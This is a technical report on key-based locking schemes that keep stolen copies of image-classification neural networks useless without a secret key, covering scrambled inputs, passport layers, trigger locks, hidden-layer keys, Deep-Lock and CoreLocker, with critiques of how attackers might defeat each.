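# Key-based usage control for neural networks that are updated after deployment

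## What a model lock is and whom it is meant to stop

Key-based usage control is a group of techniques for controlling who can use a trained neural network once other people have copies of it. The owner alters the network so that it works as before only with a secret access key, and sends the key to the people allowed to use it. Anyone who copies the altered network, called the locked model, without the key gets a file that loads and runs normally but gives answers no better than guesses.

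This report refers to three parties. The model owner trained the model and decides who may use it. An authorised user holds the model and has received the key. An attacker has a copy of the locked model but not the key.

### Weights, filters and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. The calculation runs in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. In networks for images, many layers consist of filters, which are small blocks of weights that slide across the picture. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a 5 × 5 × 3 filter on a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 values underneath (25 pixels with three colour values each), sums the products and adds one more number, the bias.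 The filter fits into 28 × 28 positions, so it turns the image into a 28 × 28 grid of numbers. Six filters give six grids, which form the next layer's input. Filters in the first layer often come to respond to edges, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. The last layer produces one score per class, such as "cat" or "truck", and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

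Training sets the network's weights. It runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, then repeats these steps until the error stops falling much. The owner pays for the resulting list of numbers, which can be expensive to produce. In *CoreLocker*, Wang, Ma and colleagues cite 355 GPU-years and $4.6 million for one training run of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

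Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network, usually on new data. It can change all the weights or only some of them. Owners and authorised users fine-tune a model to keep it current or fit it to a new task. Attackers fine-tune a locked model to try to make it work without the key.

### How a copy gets out

When a model runs only on its owner's servers, customers send inputs and receive answers but never hold the weights. Problems arise when copies of the model run elsewhere.

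One such copy is the licensed model on a customer's machine. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes how Google offers its Gemini models for installation in a customer's own data centre, including in a fully disconnected version. The customer may not be able to read the weights off the machine, but the copy is outside the owner's premises. Customers' copies can leak. In January 2024 somebody posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer.

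The other common case is a model inside a phone app, where every phone with the app holds the model file. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models with no protection. App developers often license such models from specialist vendors like Face++ and SenseTime, so a stolen model may belong to the vendor rather than the app's developer.

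Those counts are six years old. A newer one covers Apple's own system models rather than the products of app makers. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) examined 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found unencrypted learned weights in 368 of them. Part of this evidence is weak, since 43 of the 281 unencrypted weight blobs passed the test only on samples in which every value was the same.

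### Why encryption and watermarks leave a gap

Encrypting the model file protects it in storage, but the phone has to decrypt the file to run the model, which puts the plain weights in memory. Sun and colleagues built a tool that runs an app, finds the decrypted model in memory and copies it out. It worked on 66% of the apps that protected their models, and they call the technique unsophisticated. Some vendors had encrypted the same file several times, and the tool still found the plain version in memory. In *SoK*, an overview of attacks on phone models, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) still count decryption at run time as an opening for theft, though they add that custom encryption and unusual software make complete extraction harder in practice.

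A watermark, by contrast, helps the owner only after a theft. The owner hides a mark in the network, such as a pattern in the weights or a prearranged odd answer to certain inputs, and can later use it to show that a suspect copy is theirs. The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, but people still downloaded it, tested it and made new versions of it. Mensch's public response on the page where it appeared was that the poster "might consider attribution". *NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) points out that a watermarked model performs very well in most cases, so it remains worth stealing. Huang and colleagues note that the proof can also fail, because a thief who converts the model to another format, or wraps it in an app that alters its inputs and outputs, may disturb the responses the owner needs for the check.

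A lock is meant to remove the reason for stealing a model. An owner can use a lock and a watermark together, and *CHIP* (Xu, Cui and Chang, 2025) combines them in one scheme.

### Locking and unlocking as functions

*Deep-Lock* (2020), an early locking scheme, distinguishes a model's key from the product key of ordinary software. Ordinary software verifies the product key before letting the user in, and a person who holds the program can try to remove the code that performs this check. A locked model needs no such check, because its calculations come out wrong without the key.

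The cleanest definition comes from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, the paper that introduced the AdaLoc scheme. Number the weights of a network from 1 to *d* and write them as a list θ. Choose a small set *S* of positions to protect. The key is a set of index–value pairs,

κ = { (*i*, *v*ᵢ) : *i* ∈ *S* },

where *v*ᵢ is the weight that belongs at position *i*. Locking is a function Φ that takes the weights and the key and returns a list with zero at every position in *S* and no change anywhere else. Unlocking is a function Ψ that takes the locked list and the key and writes each *v*ᵢ back at position *i*.

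Suppose a network has six weights, θ = (0.3, −1.2, 0.1, 0.8, 2.0, −0.4), and we protect positions 2 and 5. The key κ is {(2, −1.2), (5, 2.0)}, and the locked model is (0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0, −0.4). Writing the two values back restores the original weights exactly, so an authorised user loses no accuracy. In symbols, Ψ(Φ(θ, κ), κ) = θ.

Instead of zeros, Zhou and colleagues overwrite the chosen weights with values from the network's normal range, so that the changes do not stand out. They keep the positions and original values secret. In their tests on ResNet-18, a standard image network with more than 11 million weights, changing 275 of them reduced accuracy on a ten-class task to 10%.

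Wang and colleagues warn in a footnote that their key is not a cryptographic key. A good cryptographic key is a random string, so one can calculate how long it would take to guess. The values in a weight key come from training, and more training might reproduce them or find others that work just as well.

Other locks use keys that do not fit this definition. The survey *Turn Passive to Active* (2023) describes schemes in which authorised users transform every input before it reaches the model, schemes that need a particular token in the input, and one that derives the key from physical characteristics unique to a single device. In *LymphNode* (Pei, Liu and Liu, 2026), the key is a 32-bit string hidden in the input. Xu and colleagues use a "passport", a set of numbers that the user feeds to special layers. The requirements below also apply to these locks.

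### What counts as useless

A lock on a classifier works if the locked classifier is no more accurate than guessing. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images from each of 10 classes, and the CIFAR-100 test set has 100 images from each of 100 classes. A program that answers "frog" for every CIFAR-10 test image is therefore right 10% of the time, and one that gives the same answer for every CIFAR-100 test image is right 1% of the time. Picking classes at random gives the same accuracy on average. This is the chance level, 1/*K* for *K* equally frequent classes.

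A lock can reduce unauthorised users to chance-level accuracy by returning either random answers or the same answer every time. *ActiveGuard* (2021) describes a scheme that returns random answers to unauthorised users, whose accuracy was 10% on CIFAR-10 and 8.92% on MNIST, a ten-class collection of handwritten digits. In the *CoreLocker* paper, Wang and colleagues take the constant answer as their ideal. They imagine a network with every weight set to zero, which produces the same scores for every picture and is therefore right about only one class.

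Chance accuracy is 1/*K* for *K* equally common classes, so a locked model that scores 10% is at chance on CIFAR-10 but ten times better than chance on CIFAR-100. When some classes are more common than others, always guessing the most common one beats 1/*K*, so 1/*K* is the wrong baseline. Chance-level accuracy also describes only the network's outputs. In the ResNet-18 example, more than 99.99% of the weights still had their trained values, which is why people try to repair locked models.

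### What a lock has to do

Zhou and colleagues drew up a table of requirements for such schemes, and the AdaLoc paper adds one about updates. Between them they come to this:

1. Without the key the model is useless, which for a classifier means accuracy at or near chance level.
2. With the key it recovers its full accuracy. A weight key does this by construction. Schemes that retrain the network to accept a key can cost authorised users some accuracy, a fault that Xu and colleagues find in the first passport scheme.
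3. The key is small. Owners may want to keep it in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor, and the one that Zhou and colleagues had in mind offers about 10 megabytes. At four bytes for a position and four for a value, 275 pairs take up about 2 kilobytes, against some 44 megabytes for the whole network.
4. An attacker cannot win back the accuracy without the key at a reasonable cost. Zhou and colleagues also want the altered weights to be hard to tell from normal ones.
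5. The lock survives updates. After fine-tuning, the new version of the model is still useless without the key and works fully with it.

It is hard to design a lock that both resists attackers and survives updates, because attackers and authorised users may both fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning should improve the model for an authorised user, but the same procedure should not let an attacker get useful performance from the locked copy.

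### The attacker

The papers on weight keys make mostly the same assumptions about the attacker. The attacker has a complete copy of the locked model, can read and change every weight (white-box access), and knows the network's architecture, which is realistic because most companies build on published designs. The attacker also has some computing power and a little data similar to the owner's training data. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can fine-tune the model, prune it (delete weights), distil it (train a second network to imitate it) or attach new parts. Huang and colleagues give some support to these assumptions. They consider attacks on the model file more practical than attacks that require control of another user's inputs, because the file ships to every device.

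Wang and colleagues, in the *CoreLocker* paper, and Zhou and colleagues both assume that the attacker has limited data, because an attacker with plenty could train a competitive model and would have little reason to steal one. This reasoning seems right for a small image classifier. It is weaker for large models, where computing is a big part of the cost, and someone with the data but without several million dollars would still gain from a stolen copy. There is also no agreed amount of data that counts as "limited". A lock might resist an attacker with 1% of the training data but fail against one with 10%, so a claim of resistance means little unless the reader knows how much data the attacker had.

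The assumptions exclude some thefts. Wang and colleagues do not consider attacks on the hardware that stores the key, and they assume that the leaked copy is locked. But an authorised user's machine has to combine the key and the model. If it does so in ordinary memory, a thief can copy the unlocked model with the same trick that defeats file encryption. The Mistral leak came from inside a customer's company, and a lock would not have helped if the employee had posted the key along with the file.

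Some schemes assume a different attacker. Xu and colleagues consider a registered user with a genuine passport who tries to remove the watermark or forge a new passport. Pei and colleagues assume someone who can send inputs and read the answers but cannot see the key, the memory or the gradients (the signals that guide training). This assumption excludes someone who has copied the model out of a phone app. That person would have the weights, and might be able to break a lock that withstands queries alone.

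## Keys supplied with the input or to special layers

The locks in this section let an authorised user run the model without restoring any weights. Instead, the user supplies the key at every use, by altering the input, feeding secret numbers to certain layers or running the model on a particular chip. The owner usually builds the lock in during training, so that the network learns to give correct answers only when the key is present.

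### Scrambled inputs

One way to do this is to train the network on scrambled pictures and keep the scrambling secret. Chen and Wu proposed a lock with transformed inputs in 2018. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, use a scrambling that is easy to follow:

1. Cut the picture into square blocks of *M* × *M* pixels.
2. Write each block out as a list. A colour pixel has three values, so the list has 3*M*² entries.
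3. Use the key to generate one random order for these entries, and rearrange every block's list in that order.
4. Put the blocks back where they were.

For example, a grey 2 × 2 block might have the values 10 and 20 in the top row and 30 and 40 below, and the key might give the order (3, 1, 4, 2). The third value then comes first, followed by the first, fourth and second, so (10, 20, 30, 40) becomes (30, 10, 40, 20). The same order turns a neighbouring block (5, 5, 90, 90) into (90, 5, 90, 5). The blocks stay in place, which preserves the coarse layout of the picture, so the network can still learn from it.

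The owner otherwise trains the network as usual, adjusting the weights to reduce the error between its output for *T*ₖ(*x*) and the correct label for *x*, where *T*ₖ is the shuffle with key *k*. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with 4 × 4 blocks reached 92.26% accuracy on test images shuffled with the correct key, against 95.45% for an unprotected network. It scored 20.01% with a wrong key and 27.11% on unshuffled images, so an attacker who doesn't shuffle the images still does almost three times as well as guessing.

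The same two researchers went further the next year. MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, added a second transformation, which inverts brightness: at positions that the key selects, a value *v* between 0 and 255 becomes 255 − *v*. They averaged the wrong-key results over 1,000 random keys. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Transformation and block size | Possible keys (about) | Right key | Wrong key | Plain pictures |
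|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle, 2 × 2 | 5 × 10⁸ | 94.76 | 36.36 | 31.43 |
| Shuffle, 4 × 4 | 10⁶¹ | 92.58 | 20.23 | 27.77 |
| Shuffle, 16 × 16 | 10¹⁸⁸⁴ | 77.24 | 10.57 | 13.36 |
| Inversion, 4 × 4 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 93.41 | 12.67 | 12.17 |
| Inversion, 8 × 8 | 6 × 10⁵⁷ | 91.54 | 71.35 | 79.51 |
| Inversion, 16 × 16 | 10²³¹ | 92.68 | 88.27 | 89.00 |

For shuffling, bigger blocks make a tighter lock but cost authorised users a lot of accuracy. For inversion, bigger blocks destroy the lock. With 16 × 16 blocks there are about 10²³¹ possible keys, and practically any of them will do. So the number of possible keys says little about how well such a lock works. (It also overstates the number in use. In these experiments a 64-bit number generated each key, which allows at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ of them.)

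Nearly right keys also work. With 4 × 4 blocks, swapping two entries of the correct shuffle lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by only 1.79 percentage points on average. An attacker can therefore improve a guess step by step by watching the accuracy rise, which is not possible with a password that fails if one letter is wrong.

Combining the two transformations gave better results, especially on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. With shuffling alone in 2 × 2 blocks, the network was still 46.57% accurate when given a wrong key. With both shuffling and inversion in 4 × 4 blocks, its accuracy was 0.21% with a wrong key and 72.15% with the right one, close to the unprotected network's 73.70%.

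The key takes almost no storage, and the shuffle adds no noticeable time. But the network has learned to work with one particular shuffle, so changing the key means training again, which took 200 passes through the data in the CIFAR experiments. For the same reason, all customers who share a model share a key.

### Passport layers

Fan and colleagues took a different route in 2019 and put the key inside the network. Most image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the output of each filter. Xu and colleagues write the calculation as

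output = γ · (*z* − μ)/σ + β,

where *z* is the filter's output, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are two trained numbers per filter. Normally γ and β sit in the model file with the other weights. In a passport layer they do not. The layer computes them from a secret passport *p*, which consists of two arrays of numbers with the same dimensions as the layer's input. It runs its own filters *W* over each array and averages the results:

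γ = average(*W* ∗ *p*γ), β = average(*W* ∗ *p*β).

If the normalised value is 1.5 and the right passport gives γ = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the layer outputs 1.3. If a wrong passport gives γ = −0.3 and β = 0.9, the layer outputs 0.45 for the same value. Errors like this in every filter of several layers ruin the final answer.

The training objective Xu and colleagues describe adds up three errors. The first is the ordinary classification error with the passport in use, and the second is the same error with normal, stored values of γ and β. The third concerns ownership. The owner encodes a copyright text as a row of +1s and −1s, and training penalises any γ whose sign differs from the corresponding entry, or whose size is below a small threshold such as 0.1, so that the signs of γ come to encode the text.

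An owner who only wants to be able to prove ownership of a model trained this way can give customers the branch with stored values, which works for anybody, and keep the passport in case of a dispute. To control usage, the owner must give customers only the passport branch. AprilPyone and Kiya list an accuracy of 94.62% on CIFAR-10 for the version by Fan and colleagues that requires a passport, and 10% without the right one. MaungMaung and Kiya cite Fan and colleagues' estimates that it takes 15–30% more time to train and 10% more time per use.

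The method may also reduce accuracy. When Xu and colleagues re-ran it on ResNet-18, the passport branch reached 92.89% on CIFAR-10, against 95.00% for an unprotected network, and 71.54% against 76.39% on CIFAR-100. They attribute the loss to the ownership text, because the same filters have to recognise pictures and produce the prescribed signs. Later passport schemes insert a small two-layer network between the averaged values and γ. This network takes over part of that work, and most of the loss disappears.

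A new passport normally requires a new training run, because the filters and the passport have to fit each other. To give each of 50 licensees their own passport, an owner would have to train 50 times. With *CHIP*, the scheme by Xu and colleagues, the owner instead trains one master model and keeps it private. For each licensee, the owner then adjusts only the small two-layer network and a copy of the passport, pushing the new passport as far as possible from all earlier ones while keeping γ and β close to their original values. This takes 5,000 optimisation steps and no training data. A special hash function, for which only the owner can produce collisions, lets every passport lead to the same ownership text.

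Xu and colleagues also found that existing passport layers accept slightly wrong passports because averaging smooths out small differences, so they added a direct connection from the passport to γ and β. In a test with five licensees, each model performed about as well as the unprotected model when given its own passport, but scored below 21% when given any of the other four. That is still up to twice the chance level, but it makes one licensee's passport of little use with another's copy.

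### One key bit per neuron

In a hardware-protected neural network (HPNN), which Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed in 2020, the key is a string of bits inside the chip that runs the model. A neuron normally computes a weighted sum *z* of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and passes it through a simple function *f*. A common choice for *f* is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the protected network, a key bit *k* decides whether the sum changes sign first:

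output = *f*((−1)ᵏ · *z*).

If *z* = 2 and *k* = 0, the neuron outputs 2. If *k* = 1, the sum becomes −2 and the neuron outputs 0. The owner trains the network on the ordinary classification error with these sign changes in place, so the weights fit that particular string of bits. On a chip without the key, every neuron whose bit should be 1 outputs 0 when it should output a positive number, and vice versa.

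Judging by the formula, an owner could convert a model from one key to another in seconds, without retraining it. Flipping a neuron's key bit and reversing the signs of its incoming weights and bias leaves the output unchanged, because the two changes cancel out. Getting the new key into chips that customers already have is harder. The same arithmetic means that the only errors in an attacker's stolen weights are reversed signs, and within a neuron the incoming weights and bias are either all reversed or all correct.

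Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Authority Backdoor* that these locks depend on special hardware, which customers may not have and which can leak its secrets through side channels such as power use or timing.

### Secret triggers

Other locks are based on backdoor attacks, in which somebody tampers with the training data so that the network behaves normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. A trigger lock reverses this, so that the network behaves normally only when the input contains the trigger.

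Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ModelLock*, use a whole style of picture as the trigger. The owner writes a short instruction such as "with oil pastel" and gives it to a diffusion model, a program that generates or edits images from text. The program edits 95% of the training pictures, and the owner blends each result with its original and keeps the correct label. The other 5% stay unedited and get a wrong label. The owner then fine-tunes a public model on the mixture, minimising

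error(edited pictures, right labels) + error(plain pictures, wrong labels).

The first part teaches the task and the second part creates the lock. To use the model, an authorised user must edit each new picture with the same instruction, diffusion model and settings. Across five collections of photographs and four starting models, average accuracy was 93.94% for unlocked models. Locked models averaged about 92% with the key and about 6% without it. These averages include both style instructions and instructions to add an object to the background, but the style instructions locked better. On a collection of pet photographs, one model whose lock used a baseball still got 48.5% of unedited pictures right.

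Some of the locked accuracies are exactly 0%, but this is weaker evidence of protection than it seems. Gao and colleagues add a class that no real picture belongs to and use it as the wrong label, so the locked network puts plain pictures there. An attacker with the model file can delete that class and take the one with the next-highest score. The 0% accuracy does not measure how often this second choice is right.

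*ModelLock* also works less well on medical images. For chest X-rays, Gao and colleagues measure how often the network ranks an image with a given disease above one without it; guessing would score 0.5. One unprotected network scored 0.840, and its locked version still scored 0.702 without the key. They count this as effective locking. The loss of quality is clear, but a lock should make the network useless without the key, and this one still ranks about 70% of pairs correctly.

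Changing the key means choosing a new instruction, editing nearly all the training pictures again and repeating the fine-tuning. This takes less computation than training from scratch, since the underlying public model stays the same. Each use also takes extra computation, because users have to run every picture through a diffusion model first.

The trigger in *Authority Backdoor* is much smaller, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. Yang and colleagues want to derive the patch from a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences give each chip its own response, so that the model works on one device only. They train on two sets of data at once. In the first, every picture carries the patch and its right label. In the second, the pictures have no patch and each gets a random wrong label. The training error is

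error(patched pictures, right labels) + λ · error(plain pictures, random wrong labels),

where λ sets how heavily the second part counts. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 reached 94.13% with the patch and 6.02% without it, against 94.23% for an unprotected network. The mixture of data seems to matter a good deal. When Gao and colleagues tried a 20-pixel patch with only 5% plain pictures, the network learned to ignore the patch and got 92.7% of plain pet photographs right.

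The 6.02% is again below the 10% expected from chance, so the locked network's answers must still depend on what the picture shows. This fits Yang and colleagues' plot of the network's internal values for plain pictures, in which the classes were heavily mixed but still faintly visible. The lock is weaker on CIFAR-100, where the ResNet-18 scored 13.74% without the patch, nearly fourteen times the chance level. Authorised users got 69.90% on that dataset instead of 76.35%.

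The lock is also only weakly tied to the device. Yang and colleagues tested it without a physical chip of this kind, and the network responds to a patch of nine pixels. Anyone who sees a single patched picture on its way into the network can copy the patch, even if the chip itself is impossible to copy. A second device with a different response would need its own trained model.

### What the certificate covers

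Yang and colleagues found that an attacker who searches for a substitute patch can restore almost all the accuracy. They counter this with randomised smoothing, which has a mathematical guarantee, so they call the lock "certifiable".

Smoothing works as follows. The owner trains the network on pictures with random noise of strength σ added to every pixel value. At use, the program makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the leading answer comes up with a probability of at least *p*. Then no change to the picture smaller than

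*R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. With σ = 0.9 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 1.15.

This certifies that an answer is stable. For a picture without the patch, the answer is usually wrong, so the certificate guarantees that it will stay wrong if somebody alters the picture slightly. It cannot guarantee that no substitute patch exists, because the genuine patch turns wrong answers into right ones. For those pictures, the patch must therefore change the picture by more than the radius *R*, and an attacker can make changes just as large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each of the 27 colour values in a 3 × 3 patch by 0.5 is a change of size 2.6, more than twice the radius in the example.

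The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed program with its weights fixed. An attacker who has the file can run the network without the noise and the voting, or fine-tune it. Yang and colleagues report no certified radii for their models. Their evidence that smoothing helps comes from experiments with one attack, a patch search that had worked before but gained almost nothing on the smoothed ResNet-18.

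It greatly reduces accuracy for authorised users. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed ResNet-18 got 78.48% with the patch, down from 94.13%, and 14.34% without it. Another experiment in the same paper gives 73.9% for the same network and noise level. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy with the patch was 18.52%, about two thirds lower than the unprotected network's 56.27%, while users without the patch got 12.18%.

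### A trigger lock without retraining

All the trigger locks so far need training data and a training run. In 2025 Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, showed how to install one by editing a few weights of a finished network. Their basic lock has three parts:

1. **A detector.** The owner replaces one filter in a fairly early layer with random numbers, and sets its bias so that it outputs zero for ordinary pictures. A computer search then finds a small patch for the corner of the picture that makes this filter respond strongly.
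2. **A conduit.** In each later layer, the owner sets one filter to pass the detector's signal on unchanged.
3. **A disruptor.** In the last layer, the owner replaces the biases of the class scores with large random numbers. The weights that connect the detector's signal to the scores get values that cancel these numbers when the signal arrives.

Suppose there are three classes, the original biases are *b* = (0.1, 0.2, −0.3), the disruptor is *d* = (5, −40, 30) and the signal has strength 2. The owner sets the connecting weights to (*b* − *d*)/2 = (−2.45, 20.1, −15.15). When the picture contains the patch, the last layer adds *d* + 2 × (−2.45, 20.1, −15.15), which equals *b*. Without the patch, it adds *d*, so the network predicts class 3 for almost any picture.

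The search for the patch is the only training objective, and the owner needs no data. A new key requires a new random filter, a new patch and another round of edits, so an owner can keep one base model and give each customer a copy with a different lock. Sutton and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers and two object detectors, with 40 to 50 random detectors per position. The unlocked models performed close to the originals in nearly all cases. The detector is unreliable in a very early layer because it has too few inputs, and in a late layer the patch has to be so big that it covers part of the picture.

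For this lock, a false positive is an ordinary picture that sets off the detector. Sutton and colleagues prove two limits on how often this happens. Under the first, which applies before the owner draws the random filter, a false positive is unlikely if the filter has many inputs and the values it receives from real pictures vary in only a few main directions. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction, so the filter hardly responds.

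The second limit applies to a detector that is already in place. The owner runs it on *m* independent samples and counts the number *n* that set it off. The true rate of false positives is then at most

1 − (1 − *n*/*m* − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2*m*ε²)),

for whichever positive ε makes this smallest. With 2,000 samples and no false positives, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.04, and the guaranteed rate is about 4.3%. With 100,000 samples it is about 0.7%. The real rate is probably far lower, since Sutton and colleagues saw no ordinary picture that produced a stronger response than the trigger in any experiment. They also counted many positions within each picture as separate samples, and neighbouring parts of one photograph are not really independent.

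Both limits show only that customers' ordinary pictures will rarely unlock the model by accident. They don't cover an attacker who deliberately tries to remove the lock, which looks feasible in the basic version. The attacker can read the disruptor *d* and the connecting weights in the file. The original biases equal *d* plus the connecting weights times the strength of the signal, so the attacker lacks only the signal strength. Sutton and colleagues present the basic version for clarity and recommend using several interacting detectors and disruptors, with some effort to hide them. In their experience, even mild hiding makes a lock hard to find, but they do not measure this.

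### Keys in the hidden layers

Two schemes from 2026 act on the values that pass between layers. One, *SpanKey* (Yan, 2026), uses a small set of basis vectors as its secret. At each use, the program mixes these vectors in random proportions and multiplies the hidden values by factors computed from the mixture. Any mixture of the secret vectors is a valid key, so the key looks different every time.

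Yan's most useful result is that a network trained only with right keys can learn to ignore the key, which Yan calls key absorption. Yan first trained a ResNet-18 this way, as AprilPyone and Kiya do with their shuffled pictures. On CIFAR-10 the network scored 90.4% with a right key, 90.1% with a wrong one and 81.8% with none. The training objective did not penalize correct answers under a wrong key. Something similar may explain why brightness inversion in large blocks fails, although MaungMaung and Kiya did not test this.

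Yan fixed the problem by adding a penalty that trained the network to choose an extra "reject" class under wrong keys. Accuracy was then 90.3% with a right key and 0% otherwise. As in *ModelLock*, an attacker can remove the extra class, and Yan found that a little fine-tuning afterwards restores a stolen model. The structure of the keys also matters. In a control experiment that drew right and wrong keys from the same random distribution, the penalty had no effect, and accuracy was 89.5% with right keys and 89.4% with wrong ones.

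*LymphNode* does not change the trained weights. By default, it adds a fixed pattern of noise to the hidden activations. Pei and colleagues search for the most damaging pattern using fewer than 100 images. With this noise in 60% of the channels, a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.5% to 13.6%, whereas random noise of the same strength reduced it only to 85.4%.

The 32 bits of the key are encoded in 32 values that the first layer computes from the picture. The program reads each value *y* as 0 if the whole-number part of 64 × |*y*| is even and as 1 if it is odd. For example, 0.42 gives 26, which is read as 0, and 0.43 gives 27, which is read as 1. The user's software alters the picture very slightly until all 32 bits match the key, and the program then cancels the noise. An ordinary picture has about a one in four billion chance of passing. Changing the key takes almost no work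 because the noise does not depend on it.

A person who can edit the program can remove the step that adds the noise, just as they could remove a product-key check, and this leaves the correct weights. Pei and colleagues assume the attacker cannot do this.

### Changing the model later

If the owner of a *ModelLock* classifier fine-tuned it on new, unedited photographs with correct labels, the network would learn to work without the key. To preserve the lock, the owner has to edit the new photographs with the secret instruction and also mix in unedited ones with wrong labels. Each update to *Authority Backdoor* and *SpanKey* models also has to repeat both parts of the original training. With scrambled inputs, the owner only has to scramble the new photographs, but the training error includes no term that keeps accuracy low for other inputs, so the owner would have to test the lock again after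 every update.

Keeping the model locked is harder still if an authorised user updates it. The user has the key and can fine-tune on keyed pictures, but has no particular reason to spend computing time on keeping the model useless to others. The owner would have to supply the locking data and trust the user to include it in the training.

In a passport layer, γ and β depend on the filters. If an update makes a filter 10% stronger, its γ also grows by 10%, so whoever updates the model must have the passport in place throughout. With *CHIP*, the owner can update the private master model, but must then derive a new model for each licensee and send it out. A hardware-protected network can keep its key as long as training uses the right sign changes. An update on an ordinary computer without the key would start from a network that does not work.

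Owners can update a model more easily if they add the lock after training. They keep an unlocked original, update it as usual and install the lock again, which takes a few edits for the method of Sutton and colleagues or a new search for the noise pattern in *LymphNode*. A customer who fine-tunes a locked copy, however, may disturb the lock. In the three-class example, if fine-tuning raises the detector's signal from 2 to 2.1, the disruptor no longer cancels exactly. The scores are then off by −0.2, 2.0 and −1.5, which is enough to change some answers even with the right patch. The customer could prevent this by freezing the detector, the layers before it, the conduit and the weights at the end. If the lock comes from training, nobody can list the parts to freeze, because the locked behaviour is spread over the whole network.

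## Keys made of the model's own weights

An owner can also train a network normally and lock it afterwards by changing its weights. The key contains what a user needs to restore them. Users don't have to modify their inputs, and the owner can list which weights the lock affects. The four locks in this section differ mostly in how many weights they change. One changes all of them, one removes about a twentieth, and the other two alter a few hundred or a few dozen.

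### Deep-Lock: every weight

*Deep-Lock* encrypts the whole network, one weight at a time, with two components of AES, a standard cipher. The first is a key schedule, a procedure that expands a short master key into a long series of further keys, here one per weight. The second is an S-box, a fixed table that replaces each possible byte (a group of eight bits) with another byte. To lock a weight *w*ᵢ, the owner's program does the following:

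1. It takes the weight in binary, as the computer stores it.
2. It combines these bits with the weight's own key *k*ᵢ by XOR, an operation that flips every bit where the key has a 1.
3. It looks up the result in the S-box.
4. It reads the new bits as a number and stores this in place of the weight.

If *S* is the S-box and ⊕ stands for XOR, locking and unlocking are

*w*′ᵢ = *S*[*w*ᵢ ⊕ *k*ᵢ], *w*ᵢ = *S*⁻¹[*w*′ᵢ] ⊕ *k*ᵢ.

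Suppose the program stores weights as 32-bit numbers and encrypts them byte by byte. The first byte of the weight 0.5 is 00111111. If the first byte of its key is 01101100, the XOR gives 01010011, which the AES table replaces with 11101101. The first byte of a 32-bit number holds the sign and most of the exponent, so the locked weight lies between −2.5 × 10²⁷ and −10²⁸ whatever the other three bytes are, and a network full of such weights produces meaningless output.

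An authorised user enters the master key with every query, and the program decrypts the weights for that query only. No decrypted copy stays in memory between queries, so a thief would have to copy the weights during a query.

The tests used three small networks. With the right key, accuracy was the same as before locking: 99.22% on MNIST, 90.99% on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing) and 77.78% on CIFAR-10. With 100 random wrong keys, it averaged 9.67%, 10.47% and 9.97%. The largest network had 1.25 million weights, about a ninth as many as a ResNet-18, and was already noticeably slower than its unprotected version. Dedicated hardware could reduce the delay by decrypting many weights at once.

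The encryption seems to have a weakness that these tests do not cover. Rearranging the formula gives *k*ᵢ = *S*⁻¹[*w*′ᵢ] ⊕ *w*ᵢ, so anyone who knows the original value of a weight can compute that weight's key. Owners often start from a public model, and an attacker can look up the original values of any layers they leave unchanged. The ordinary AES key schedule is reversible, so if *Deep-Lock* uses it unchanged, an attacker who knows the original values of four neighbouring 32-bit weights can recover the 128-bit master key and decrypt the whole network. AES prevents this by repeating its substitutions over at least ten rounds and mixing the bytes in between.

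### CoreLocker: one filter in twenty

In CoreLocker, the owner removes the most influential filters from the network and leaves zeros in their place. The removed weights become the key, and CoreLocker uses no encryption. Wang and colleagues offer two ways of finding the most influential filters.

One way to choose which filters to remove is by their ℓ1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights. A filter with the weights 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 has an ℓ1-norm of 1.5, and a filter with the weights 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2 has an ℓ1-norm of 0.6. The owner removes the filters with the highest ℓ1-norms, along with the weights in the next layer that use their outputs, but leaves the first and last layers intact. The reasoning is that large weights produce large outputs, which have more influence on the following layers.

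The other criterion is γ, the multiplier in the normalisation layers. Its values are already in the file, so the owner only has to sort them. For networks with normalisation layers, γ also looks like the more direct measure. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles the mean and standard deviation of its output, which normalisation then cancels, whereas doubling γ makes the normalised output vary twice as much.

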